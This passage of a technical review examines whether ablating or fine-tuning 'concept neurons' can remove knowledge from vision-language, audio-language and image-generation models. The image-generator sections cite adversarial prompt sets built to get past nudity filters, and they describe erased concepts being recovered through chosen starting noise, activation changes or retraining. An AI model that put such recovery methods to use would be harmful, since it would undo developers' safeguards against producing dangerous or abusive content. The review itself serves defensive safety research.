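Disturbing the neurons that the original gradient method selected often ruined the whole caption. In one case, a description of a bear became a long string of the letter R. Disturbing the neurons that the two-stage filter selected changed the bear to "a large, dark-haired man" on the same rocks, and a bedroom to a room with a wooden floor and a large window. Requiring a neuron to react to the object's removal therefore seems to make the selection much more specific.

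The comparison is unfair to Pan and colleagues. Their score was designed for the last token before a word, but Sato and Takagi calculated it at the image tokens and added noise only there. Sato and Takagi also set the thresholds for their own filters by hand for each photograph. Even so, about 30% of the other objects went missing from captions under Sato and Takagi's method, which would be a large loss for removing one concept from a model in general use.

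The three methods also locate the relevant neurons in different parts of the model. A model has to detect an object, connect it to a concept and produce a word, and each score may favour a different stage. A high attribution score alone therefore cannot identify a definitive set of neurons for a concept. The middle stage is probably the most useful target for removing knowledge, because early neurons may handle only the picture and late ones only the word.

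### How many neurons respond to both

Unlike these methods, which all start from a particular picture, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified every feed-forward neuron in a model by the kind of token that activates it. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through LLaVA 1.5 and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. With activations scaled from 0 to 10, an example counted as visual if the neuron's activation exceeded 2 on more than four image tokens, as textual if it exceeded 3 on more than two text tokens, and as multimodal if it met both conditions. They then assigned each neuron a type based on the mix of its 50 examples.

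| Share of neurons with over 80% of one type | LLaVA 1.5 (352,256 neurons) | InternVL 2.5 (458,752 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Little response to either | 5.7% | 12.8% |

LLaVA has roughly 19,000 clearly multimodal neurons, and InternVL, a newer model, has roughly 16,000. In both models they are most common in the later layers, while visual and text neurons are concentrated in the early and middle layers. This fits the evidence that picture and word directions for a concept become more alike with depth. Nearly 70% of the neurons in each model have no clear type.

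These numbers may include neurons that respond to unrelated image and text tokens, because the definition doesn't require the two to be about the same thing. In the examples Xu and colleagues inspected, the two usually matched. One neuron responded to pictures of doughnuts and to the word, and another responded to aeroplanes and airports in both pictures and text. But their automatic explanations predicted the activations of multimodal neurons only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.235 in LLaVA. The text was also always a description of an image that the model had already processed, so a neuron that fires at the word "doughnuts" might be reacting partly to the picture.

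According to secondhand reports, Neuron Lens, a project from October 2026, found thousands of neurons in the newer Gemma 4 12B that each respond to one concept across text, images and sound. This would be the most direct support yet for concept neurons, especially as Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder. But such counts depend heavily on the thresholds and inputs used, and without those details the figure is hard to compare with the ones for LLaVA and InternVL. A count also would not show that the neurons have any causal effect.

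Shared neurons could also matter for reasoning, which is closer to technical know-how than naming objects is. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math, a text-only model, with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with a matching language part. They gave the text-only model word problems and the vision-language model geometry problems with diagrams, then listed the units that each model needed. Of the 6,312 units on either list, 4,703 (74.5%) were on both. Switching off the shared units reduced scores on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, to zero in three vision-language models. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units reduced scores much less.

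The overlap is striking, but it is weak evidence for concept neurons. A unit counted only if removing it noticeably changed the model's internal output for every problem in the set, which favors general-purpose units over topic-specific ones. A score of zero suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers altogether, rather than losing one skill. The units also include rows and columns of the attention weights, and most of those shared by the Qwen pair were there rather than in the feed-forward layers. The study compares two related models, so part of the overlap may come from their common ancestry. It does not compare how a single model responds to a picture and a word.

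If the finding holds, it complicates removal as much as it helps. A procedure for making something dangerous relies on ordinary arithmetic and multi-step reasoning, and developers would be least willing to switch off the units that support these abilities.

### Neurons with several meanings

Even a neuron that clearly responds to a concept in both pictures and words may respond to other things. Xu and colleagues found one multimodal neuron that fires strongly for doughnuts and carrots. In the best-known case, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Switching off such a neuron to remove one concept would damage the other.

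Researchers call this polysemanticity and usually attribute it to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observed phenomenon, from superposition, which is one of several possible causes. If superposition is the cause, the meanings that share a neuron are more or less arbitrary, and inspecting neurons directly is unlikely to work.

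According to Google DeepMind (2024), early researchers hoped that features would line up with individual neurons, and turned to sparse autoencoders when they did not. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found problems with relying on single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

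In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. The essay blames the muddled neurons in Inception v1's last layer on flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for studying it. With later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata makes a similar case for large language models, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

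The claim about language models comes with a technical qualification that matters for ablation. In models with gated feed-forward layers, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

$$m_i = f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{g}_i)\,(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)$$

Here **g**ᵢ holds the gate's weights. Either factor can be positive or negative, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata therefore counts the two signs as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function.

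So a neuron may have two functions even if each of its poles has only one. Setting its activation to zero disables both functions. If a developer ablated 100 neurons and the 90% figure applied to them, about 20 of the 200 poles would have more than one function, and many of the poles opposite the targeted ones would have functions unrelated to the target. A more careful intervention would block only activations of the relevant sign.

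*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, followed with more systematic evidence. It found that most neurons have a single mode, meaning they fire in one kind of context and for one reason. There are exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron that is occasionally used for "tornado". It also found that few neurons matter at any moment. The test model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks. Keeping just the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

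That result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many as the smallest. Each neuron in a large model may be easy to describe, but a developer would have more of them to find. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of Goodfire's work but notes that nobody knows whether it carries over to commercial models with unpublished designs.

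The most useful evidence on removal comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, using the J-lens, a technique that estimates from a model's gradients which words an internal vector ends up promoting. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

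For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron's contribution is clear in each context, but a developer who switched it off to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking would also interfere with its answer to a question about the Bible.

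The recent work makes a good case that people can understand what a neuron is doing in a given context. It does not show that a neuron serves only one topic, which safe ablation requires. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so ablating a single neuron may cause little damage but also have little benefit.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. The measurements by Tigges and colleagues, inneratom-ai, and Shone and Dunlap concern how language models predict words. Cammarata studied image models too, but finding one clean neuron in an image classifier and another in a language model does not show that any single neuron is clean across both modalities. A neuron with one meaning in text could have a second in pictures, which a test on text alone would not reveal. A researcher could check for this with the J-lens for Gemma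 4 12B in *jspace lenses*, a public collection, by comparing what a neuron contributes after a photograph with what it contributes after a typed word.

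## Switching off neurons shared by sounds and words

The captioning experiments showed that certain neurons cause a model to name what is in a picture, but did not show that the same neurons respond to the typed name. The most direct test of shared neurons so far uses sounds instead of pictures. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to both a sound and its written description, switched them off and tested whether the model could still recognise the sound.

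They studied three audio-language models, which take in sound and text and answer in text. In each one, an audio encoder feeds a language model that first learned from text alone, so recordings and typed words reach the same feed-forward neurons. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both use Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, which their developers trained further on audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio uses Llama-3.1-8B with frozen weights and also gives the language model a transcript whenever speech is detected.

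The recordings come from *SAKURA* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four recognition tasks: nine animals, five emotions, eight spoken languages and the speaker's gender (female or male). Each task has 500 clips, each with a multiple-choice question. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on gender and 25% on the other three tasks.

### Finding the shared neurons

For each label, such as "angry", Lin and colleagues ran the recordings and five short written descriptions through the model separately. They averaged each neuron's activation over the audio tokens of the angry clips, and did the same for the text tokens of the descriptions. Some neurons are very active whatever the input, so they subtracted each neuron's average for the other labels:

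$$d_i(c) = a_i(c) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} a_i(c')$$

Here *a*ᵢ(*c*) is the average activation of neuron *i* for label *c*, and *n* is the number of labels in the task. A neuron that averages 5.0 for angry voices and 4.9 for other emotions scores only 0.1. The researchers ranked all neurons by this score, once for audio and once for text, and kept those in the top *k* on both lists. The score measures what a neuron responds to, while an attribution score measures its contribution to the answer.

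The score is biased toward neurons whose activation varies widely on ordinary input. Wilam (2026) points out in *Calibrated concept profiles* that the same difference in activation can be large for one neuron and negligible for another, so a neuron with large swings can rank highly even if it is only weakly selective for the label. Wilam corrects for this by dividing by each neuron's usual spread, which Lin and colleagues did not do.

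Even so, the two lists overlapped far more than they would by chance. For animals in Qwen2.5-Omni, each list had *k* = 200 neurons. Two random sets of that size from the model's 530,432 feed-forward neurons would share 0.08 neurons on average. The actual lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.245, or about 79 shared neurons. Across all models and tasks, the average similarity was between 0.094 and 0.264, compared with about 0.0002 or less for random sets.

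Some of this overlap is unrelated to the particular label. In the same model, the sound of one animal and the description of a different one had an average similarity of 0.093, or about 34 shared neurons. Matching pairs overlapped more than mismatched pairs in all twelve combinations of model and task, by a factor of 1.26 to 2.77. Lin and colleagues tested this difference by shuffling the pairing of sounds and descriptions, and it was statistically significant in all nine combinations they could test. The gender task has too few labels for this test.

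The researchers also shifted the activations of the shared neurons in a direction calculated only from written descriptions. With a strong enough shift towards "happy", Qwen2.5-Omni answered that the speaker was happy for every silent clip. It gave that answer for 20% of silent clips without the shift, and for at most 45% when they shifted random neurons instead. So the shared neurons can influence an answer about audio, but this does not show that they are necessary for one.

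### Switching them off

To test that, Lin and colleagues took the shared neurons for all the labels in a task (all five emotions, for example), ablated them together at every token and asked the recognition questions again. They selected the neurons using a fifth of the clips and measured accuracy on the rest.

They repeated this for 14 values of *k*, switching off between 2 and about 500,000 neurons. A task counted as failing at the smallest set that cut accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, if accuracy stayed down for all larger sets. The ablation was "selective" if the target task failed before the other three. The table lists the number of neurons at which the target task failed, then the number for the other tasks.

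| Target task | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 5,973 / 5,973 | 984 / 123,275 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 10,336 / 26,763 | 5,862 / 180,203 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 317 / 93,948 | 74,073 / 251,664 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 5,430 / 5,430 | 19,538 / 102,782 |

The target task failed first in ten of the twelve combinations. In Qwen2.5-Omni, language recognition failed after 3,817 neurons (0.7% of the total) were switched off, while none of the other tasks failed until 107,461 were off. When the researchers resampled the test clips, nine of the ten selective results stayed selective in at least 90% of resamples. The exception was gender in Audio Flamingo 3, which was selective in only 39% and should probably not be counted. The number of neurons at which a task fails is much less certain than the order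 in which the tasks fail. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the 95% interval for the target's failure point is 133 to 5,996 neurons.

Three further comparisons help to interpret the result:

- **Random neurons.** For every set size, the researchers also switched off five random sets with the same number of neurons. On the emotion task, these reduced accuracy only at much larger sizes, so the effect depends on which neurons are switched off and not just on how many.
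- **Audio-only neurons.** As a reference, they switched off equally many of the neurons that ranked highest for audio, ignoring text. This did about as much damage as switching off the shared neurons, although between 37% and 74% of the shared neurons ranked below every neuron in the reference set. The shared neurons are clearly important for recognition, but a developer who ignored text altogether could have impaired it just as much.
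- **Synonyms.** The descriptions contained the label itself, so the neurons might have been responding to a particular word. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers replaced "angry" with "furious", "happy" with "joyful" and so on. The new sets overlapped heavily with the old ones, with a similarity of 0.52–0.53. At *k* = 4,000, ablating them cut accuracy by 16.1%, compared with 18.6% for the original sets. In this case at least, the neurons follow the meaning and not the word.

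Both exceptions are in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where recognition of animals and of languages failed at the same point as the other tasks. For languages, a likely reason is that the transcript is written in the language being spoken, so the model can read the answer without using the audio. Lin and colleagues found that at least 83% of the transcripts revealed the correct language. Transcripts can't explain the result for animals, because 94% of those clips produced an empty transcript. The frozen weights or the different language model may be responsible, but three models are too few to tell.

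### How much the model lost

"Failing" here means a fairly small loss. When emotion recognition in Qwen2.5-Omni reached its failure point, its accuracy had fallen by 13.0% of its original value, and doubling *k* increased the loss only to 18.6%. Around these set sizes, the other tasks had already lost between 3.7% and 7.4%. The effect was therefore "selective" only in that the target task crossed a threshold earlier than the others, since the model still had the target ability and its other abilities were also weakened.

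Some of the loss may also come from difficulty reading the question, because the ablation covered every token, including answer options with words such as "angry". When Lin and colleagues switched the neurons off only at the audio tokens, emotion recognition failed at 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618, about eight times as many. The effect was still selective, since the other tasks failed at 189,409.

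The other tasks are also very different from the target. Someone removing knowledge of a dangerous chemical would mostly worry about damaging knowledge of harmless chemicals, not about spoken languages. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) ran a closer comparison by switching off neurons for one emotion and testing the others. They chose the neurons using audio alone. With their two best selection methods, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni reduced accuracy on the target emotion by about 13 percentage points, with almost no loss on the others. Switching off more neurons also damaged recognition of other emotions.

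The target score alone can be misleading. One of the weaker methods selected the neurons that were most often active for an emotion. In Audio Flamingo 3, it reduced accuracy on the target emotion by 34.6 points, more than twice as much as the best methods did. But it also reduced accuracy on the other emotions by 35.3 points, so it had damaged emotion recognition in general.

### Breaking a model with a few neurons

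In the extreme case, a developer could destroy the whole model and mistake this for successful removal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B by how strongly they activated for pictures of ten kinds of object, then switched off the highest-ranked neurons first. The model produced meaningless or empty output after they switched off only five feed-forward neurons, or only four of the channels through which feed-forward layers write to the residual stream.

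For pictures of dogs, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. Switching off the same five neurons caused this collapse for all ten kinds of object, and also for questions without pictures. In InstructBLIP, the same kind of collapse required switching off at least 1,200 neurons.

A developer who had tested this ablation only on photographs of dogs would not have discovered that the model could no longer describe anything. The model would have stopped describing dogs, while switching off five random neurons would have done almost nothing, so the five chosen neurons would have seemed specific to dogs.

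Perplexity alone would have given little warning of the collapse. In the tests on pictures of cars, it stayed stable as Lu and colleagues switched off the first four neurons, even though the captions matched the pictures less and less well. The model collapsed when they switched off the fifth. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found similarly abrupt failures in text-only models, including one with 72 billion parameters that collapsed after they disabled three neurons.

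The language models inside the audio systems are also vulnerable to losing a few units. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems by switching off 90 units, some of which may be in its attention layers. DeSTA2.5-Audio contains the same model with its weights frozen. If its shared sets for animals and languages included a few such units, switching off those sets might well lower performance on both the target and the other tasks, but nobody has tested this explanation.

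Random sets are a poor safeguard against this problem. A random set of 1,618 neurons from Qwen2.5-Omni has a 0.3% chance of including any particular neuron, so five such sets will probably miss a handful of essential ones, while a method that ranks neurons by activation may select them. Wilam ablated 200 random sets of neurons in a model trained on code and found that the damage had a long tail, which five sets would be too few to measure well.

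Random sets can also be too weak as controls if they differ from the chosen neurons in other ways. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used random neurons from the same layers and changed their activations by the same amount relative to their normal variation. This had only about 1% of the effect of changing the targeted neurons. Lin and colleagues matched the layers in one of their steering tests, but not in the ablations.

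However, their ablations do not look like a general collapse. At the point where each target task failed, the models still gave a valid option letter every time, except on gender in Audio Flamingo 3, where 2% of the answers were invalid.

### Recognising a dog and knowing about dogs

Like label matching in CLIP, choosing one of a few labels for a sound tests recognition, not technical knowledge. Impairing even a simple choice among emotions or animals usually required switching off hundreds or thousands of neurons. It is unclear whether a procedure has a comparable set of neurons, or how much switching them off would damage the model's other abilities.

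The benchmark includes questions that would have tested a little more, but Lin and colleagues did not use them. For the sound of a cat, for example, Yang and colleagues also ask which physical feature the animal has, with claws as the right answer and tentacles as a wrong one. According to *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025), one of Lin and colleagues' models scored 69.85% on these questions, so at least that model could have answered many of them.

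Yang and colleagues also asked the same questions with a caption in place of the recording, such as a sentence saying that the animal is a cat. In cases where Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, an older model, had recognised the sound, it answered 51.8% of the questions correctly from the recordings and 74.4% from the captions. So a model may recognise what made a sound and still fail to use its stored knowledge about it until the name appears in text.

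Asking each question with a recording and again with a caption after an ablation would test removal much more directly. If a model could no longer answer from a cat's miaow but still chose claws when the caption named the cat, the ablation would have blocked access to the knowledge from sound without removing it. Lin and colleagues tested the ablated models only on recordings, so it is unknown whether switching off the shared neurons also blocks access from text.

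## Switching off concept neurons in image generators

Researchers can test ablation in a text-to-image generator by asking for the concept in words and checking whether it still appears in the picture. Two studies from 2026 looked for the parts of such models that produce a concept and switched them off, but found that retraining those parts worked better.

### From noise to a picture

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of open diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of, say, 50 steps. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt.

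A text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 is CLIP's, first turns the prompt into one vector per token. The network that removes the noise, called a U-Net, reads these vectors through cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries *Q* come from positions in the unfinished picture, and the keys *K* and values *V* come from the prompt's tokens. Each query and key has length *d*. Each position's query is compared with every key, and the position receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. For "a dog on a beach", the positions where the dog is forming should draw mostly on the token "dog". The U-Net also contains feed-forward layers like those in language models.

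*Cones* (2023) introduced the term "concept neurons" to diffusion models by analogy with brain cells, but applied it to individual weights. The two 2026 studies also use "neuron" loosely. One uses it for a weight in the cross-attention matrices, and the other for a whole linear module, which can contain millions of weights.

Both studies found their units using text prompts and generated images. Neither tested whether a unit responds to both a photograph and a typed word, so these units may not be concept neurons in that stricter sense. For example, a weight in a key or value matrix acts directly only on the prompt, and might process the word "dog" without encoding what dogs look like. A fuller test would need a model that can both describe and generate images.

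### Van Gogh and the dog

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated images of a concept and used CLIP to score how well each image matched the concept's name. They then calculated how sensitive this score was to each weight θᵢ in the query, key and value matrices, and selected the weights for which

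$$\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}}{\partial \theta_i}\right| > \mu + 2\sigma$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these sensitivities. The rule selected 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" and 14 for "dog".

Switching off the 23 Van Gogh neurons removed his style from the pictures but also damaged unrelated pictures, such as a realistic one of a man. The model still drew dogs after the researchers switched off the 14 neurons for "dog". Mansi and colleagues suggest that the Van Gogh neurons also held information about other concepts, and that information about dogs was spread across the whole network.

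The selection rule may explain some of the damage. Unlike the method Lin and colleagues used for sounds, it does not compare the target with other concepts, so a weight that matters for drawing any good picture could pass the threshold. Like the gradient scores for captions, the rule is also only a rough guide to the effect of switching a weight off.

The evidence consists of example pictures, without detection rates or a comparison with random neurons. The counts are also puzzlingly low, since the key and value matrices alone hold about 19 million weights and a threshold of two standard deviations would normally select far more than 23 of them. The counted units may be larger than single weights, because the paper also shows sensitivities averaged over whole attention heads. If so, 14 units would make up more of the model than 14 weights would, and it would be more striking that the dogs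 still appear.

### Is a style easier to remove than an object?

A style might depend on fewer parts of the model because it mostly affects colour and texture, while a dog has a shape, a face, fur and typical surroundings. The test for removing a style may also be easier to pass, because a picture can stop looking like a Van Gogh as soon as the brushwork changes, while a badly drawn dog still counts as a dog. Since switching off the 23 neurons damaged other pictures too, the style may have disappeared partly because the model drew worse in general.

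Some evidence suggests that knowledge of animals is hard to localise. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a concept's words contributed to the picture in each block of newer image generators. They then gave the most important blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman". In FLUX, this removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals.

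But styles also differ. In another model, PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues typically had to change the prompt in six to eight blocks to remove Picasso's style and in about twelve to remove Van Gogh's. Earlier work also points to differences between models. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) traced which layers cause objects, styles and other attributes to appear. Its successor, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), found knowledge of such attributes spread densely across the layers of several Stable Diffusion models, but in only about 5% of the layers of SD-XL, a larger version.

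Pruning experiments are harder to reconcile with a simple division between styles and objects. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) scored each weight in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, and compared the scores for prompts with and without a given concept. They reported that setting about 0.12% of the model's weights to zero could erase styles, nudity and objects.

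Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, and found that it worked better on some objects than on Van Gogh's style. A detector found no garbage truck in 99.5% of the pictures and no tench, a kind of fish, in any of them, while Van Gogh's style was absent from only 74.5%. ConceptPrune removes about a million weights from a different part of the network than the one Mansi and colleagues examined, so their dog result may depend as much on where they looked as on the concept of a dog.

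Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested models after six kinds of erasure. They changed the models' internal activations using information from the original model, without changing the prompts or weights. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and erasure method, but styles returned in only 5 of 19. A different change to the activations restored the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet, which the first test had missed, so the lower figure for styles does not show that erasure removes them more thoroughly.

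These returns also overstate how much the edited models had kept about the concept, because the intervention itself supplied information about it. When Shi and colleagues repeated one test on cats with settings fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for a random change.

### Retraining a moving set of weights

Mansi and colleagues conclude that developers should fine-tune the selected weights instead of switching them off. Their method, TRuST, selects the neurons again after every training step instead of keeping the same 14 or 23, because the set changes as the model adapts. One version penalises the number of weights above the threshold, and the other penalises how strongly the model's noise predictions depend on its weights. Both include a term that protects other concepts, using 350 captioned pictures of everyday things.

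The most detailed results concern nudity. The table shows how often five sets of prompts produced it before and after fine-tuning with the first version. The first set contains indirect requests, and researchers designed the others to get around safeguards.

| Prompt set | Original model (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.9 | 0.11 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.5 | 0.83 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.8 | 6.2 |
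| P4D | 98.9 | 0.27 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 79.7 | 1.2 |

The score for how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts fell only slightly, from 31.3 to 30.95. The exact success rates are less certain than they appear in the table, because Mansi and colleagues report 4–5% for UnlearnDiffAtk with the same version in a separate test of numerical precision. This is still a large improvement on the original model.

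The Van Gogh test used 300 prompts that each asked for an object in his style. After ten training steps, the score for the style fell from 88.3% to 18.3%, and the score for the requested objects fell from 93.3% to 81.7%. The missing objects were often roses, other flowers and trees, which Van Gogh painted frequently, so the edit had apparently weakened the generator's ability to draw some of his subjects as well as his style.

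The protective term is largely responsible for sparing related concepts. In one example, when the researchers left it out and unlearned "dog", the model also became worse at drawing cats, while mountains and rocks were unaffected. So fine-tuning does not solve the problem of shared neurons by itself, but it lets the developer correct some of the damage during training if they know which concepts to protect.

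### Neurons that serve several concepts

Li and colleagues measured this sharing directly. They adapted their method, CeFlune, from functional brain imaging, in which researchers compare a person's brain activity during a task with activity at rest. For an image generator, the "task" is a prompt such as "parachute" and "rest" is an empty prompt.

CeFlune examines 264 linear modules in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each module, it calculates how evenly the activity is spread across the output and subtracts the same measure for the input. It records this difference at every generation step, producing one curve for the concept and one for the empty prompt. Each curve is averaged over 60 random starting points. CeFlune normally selects a module if its two curves are not significantly correlated. For "parachute", it selected six modules containing 11.17 million weights.

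Li and colleagues applied this procedure to 40 concepts in seven categories. The buildings overlapped heavily with one another, but some concepts from different categories also shared modules, with a Jaccard similarity of up to 0.71. For scale, two sets of six modules have a similarity of 0.71 if they share five:

$$\frac{5}{6 + 6 - 5} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

Two random sets of six modules would usually have none in common. Li and colleagues argue that pruning shared modules, or setting their weights to zero, could damage several concepts at once, so they consider fine-tuning more suitable.

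The argument is reasonable, but the overlap reveals little about individual neurons, because two concepts could use entirely different neurons within the same module. CeFlune also compares each concept with an empty prompt rather than with other concepts, so it may select modules that respond to almost any text. A lack of significant correlation is weak evidence that a module responds to the concept, because noisy measurements can also hide a correlation. With 20 starting points, the selected modules had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the set found with all 60.

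Mansi and colleagues found overlap at what should be a finer scale, though only among closely related concepts. "Cat" and "cat on a table" shared 7 neurons and had 17 and 20 unshared neurons, respectively. Ablating the Van Gogh neurons damaged unrelated pictures, which is more direct evidence that neurons serve several concepts because it shows an effect on what the model draws.

Li and colleagues compared interventions by erasing six concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. The table gives averages. Caption match measures how well pictures fit 200 ordinary captions. The last column shows how often the erased concept returned when the researchers deliberately chose the starting noise.

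| Intervention | Concept absent (%) | Caption match | Concept returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 25.75 | – |
| Setting the selected modules' weights to zero | 87.5 | 21.47 | 88.3 |
| Fine-tuning the selected modules | 96.8 | 24.57 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning the same number of random modules | 67.1 | 25.09 | 88.6 |
| Fine-tuning random modules with about as many weights | 74.5 | 25.16 | 85.4 |

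Fine-tuning the selected modules hid the concepts more often than zeroing those modules did, and it did less general damage. Fine-tuning random modules also hid the concepts in most pictures, so although localisation helped, much of the effect came from the training itself. A developer who tested only the selected modules could easily overestimate how much the search for neurons contributed.

Fine-tuning still affected neighbouring concepts. After CeFlune erased Van Gogh, the styles of five other artists were missing from 22.8% of the pictures that should have shown them, up from 6.2%. Five unrelated objects were missing from 3.0% of their pictures, up from 0.7%. When Li and colleagues erased five concepts together, the average erasure rate fell from 96.2% to 83.9%, perhaps because the edits competed for shared modules.

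### Concepts that outlive their neurons

The dogs that still appeared after the ablation are the simplest example of a concept remaining after its neurons are switched off. Li and colleagues' test with different starting noise suggests that a concept can also remain when it seems to have been erased. The concept returned for more than half of the prompts after each of eight earlier erasure methods, and for 97% after one of them. The rate for CeFlune was 43.5%, the lowest of the nine methods.

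This test probably exaggerates how much the noise matters. Li and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt and counted a success if any of them showed the concept. After zeroing, 12.5% of ordinary pictures still showed it. If every attempt had that chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of 30 would succeed 98% of the time:

$$1 - 0.875^{30} \approx 0.98$$

This is only a rough comparison because the attempts were not independent and the rate varied between concepts. The chosen noise may also have carried information about the concept from outside the model. The high return rates show that these erasures are unreliable, but they do not measure how much knowledge remained in the weights.

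*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides better-controlled evidence, although for memorised images instead of concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce some of its training images almost exactly when given their captions. Two pruning methods remove the neurons or weights that seem responsible. One cut the share of images that the model reproduced from 98% to 20%, and the other cut it to zero. With altered inputs in place of the captions, the shares rose to 99% and 72% respectively. The same procedure did not make the model reproduce images it had not memorised, so the memorised images must still have been in the pruned models.

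Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different inputs could produce the same memorised image through different patterns of activity. The weights that one of the pruning methods selected for an image therefore depended on the input, and the selections had an overlap below 0.6 in most layers. Pruning 10% of the weights it examined instead of 1% removed the images but seriously damaged the model's other pictures. Fine-tuning the whole model against many inputs that produced memorised images reduced the share of recoverable images to 2% without lowering image quality.

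Kowalczuk and colleagues stress that removing a single memorised image is a separate task from removing a general concept. But the result shows that selecting neurons with one prompt can miss other ways of producing the same picture.

Fine-tuned models can also regain a concept through further training. Li and colleagues trained their edited model on pictures in Van Gogh's style, and the share of generated pictures without the style fell from 99% to 6.5% within 50 steps. Mansi and colleagues saw almost no return of nudity after 30 steps of a similar test, but the concept, the training data and the number of steps all differed. Neither study retrained a model that had never learned the concept, so it is hard to tell whether the Van Gogh style survived in the old weights or the model learned it again from the new pictures.

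## Removing facts about people that a model can reach by photograph or by name

A vision-language model may output a person's workplace both when a user types the person's name and when a user uploads an unlabelled portrait. Such facts are convenient for testing whether one ablation can block both routes, because the correct answer is the same short phrase on each. Experiments so far suggest that the two routes depend on mostly different neurons, and that unlearning a fact on one route often leaves it available on the other.

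### One fact, two sets of neurons

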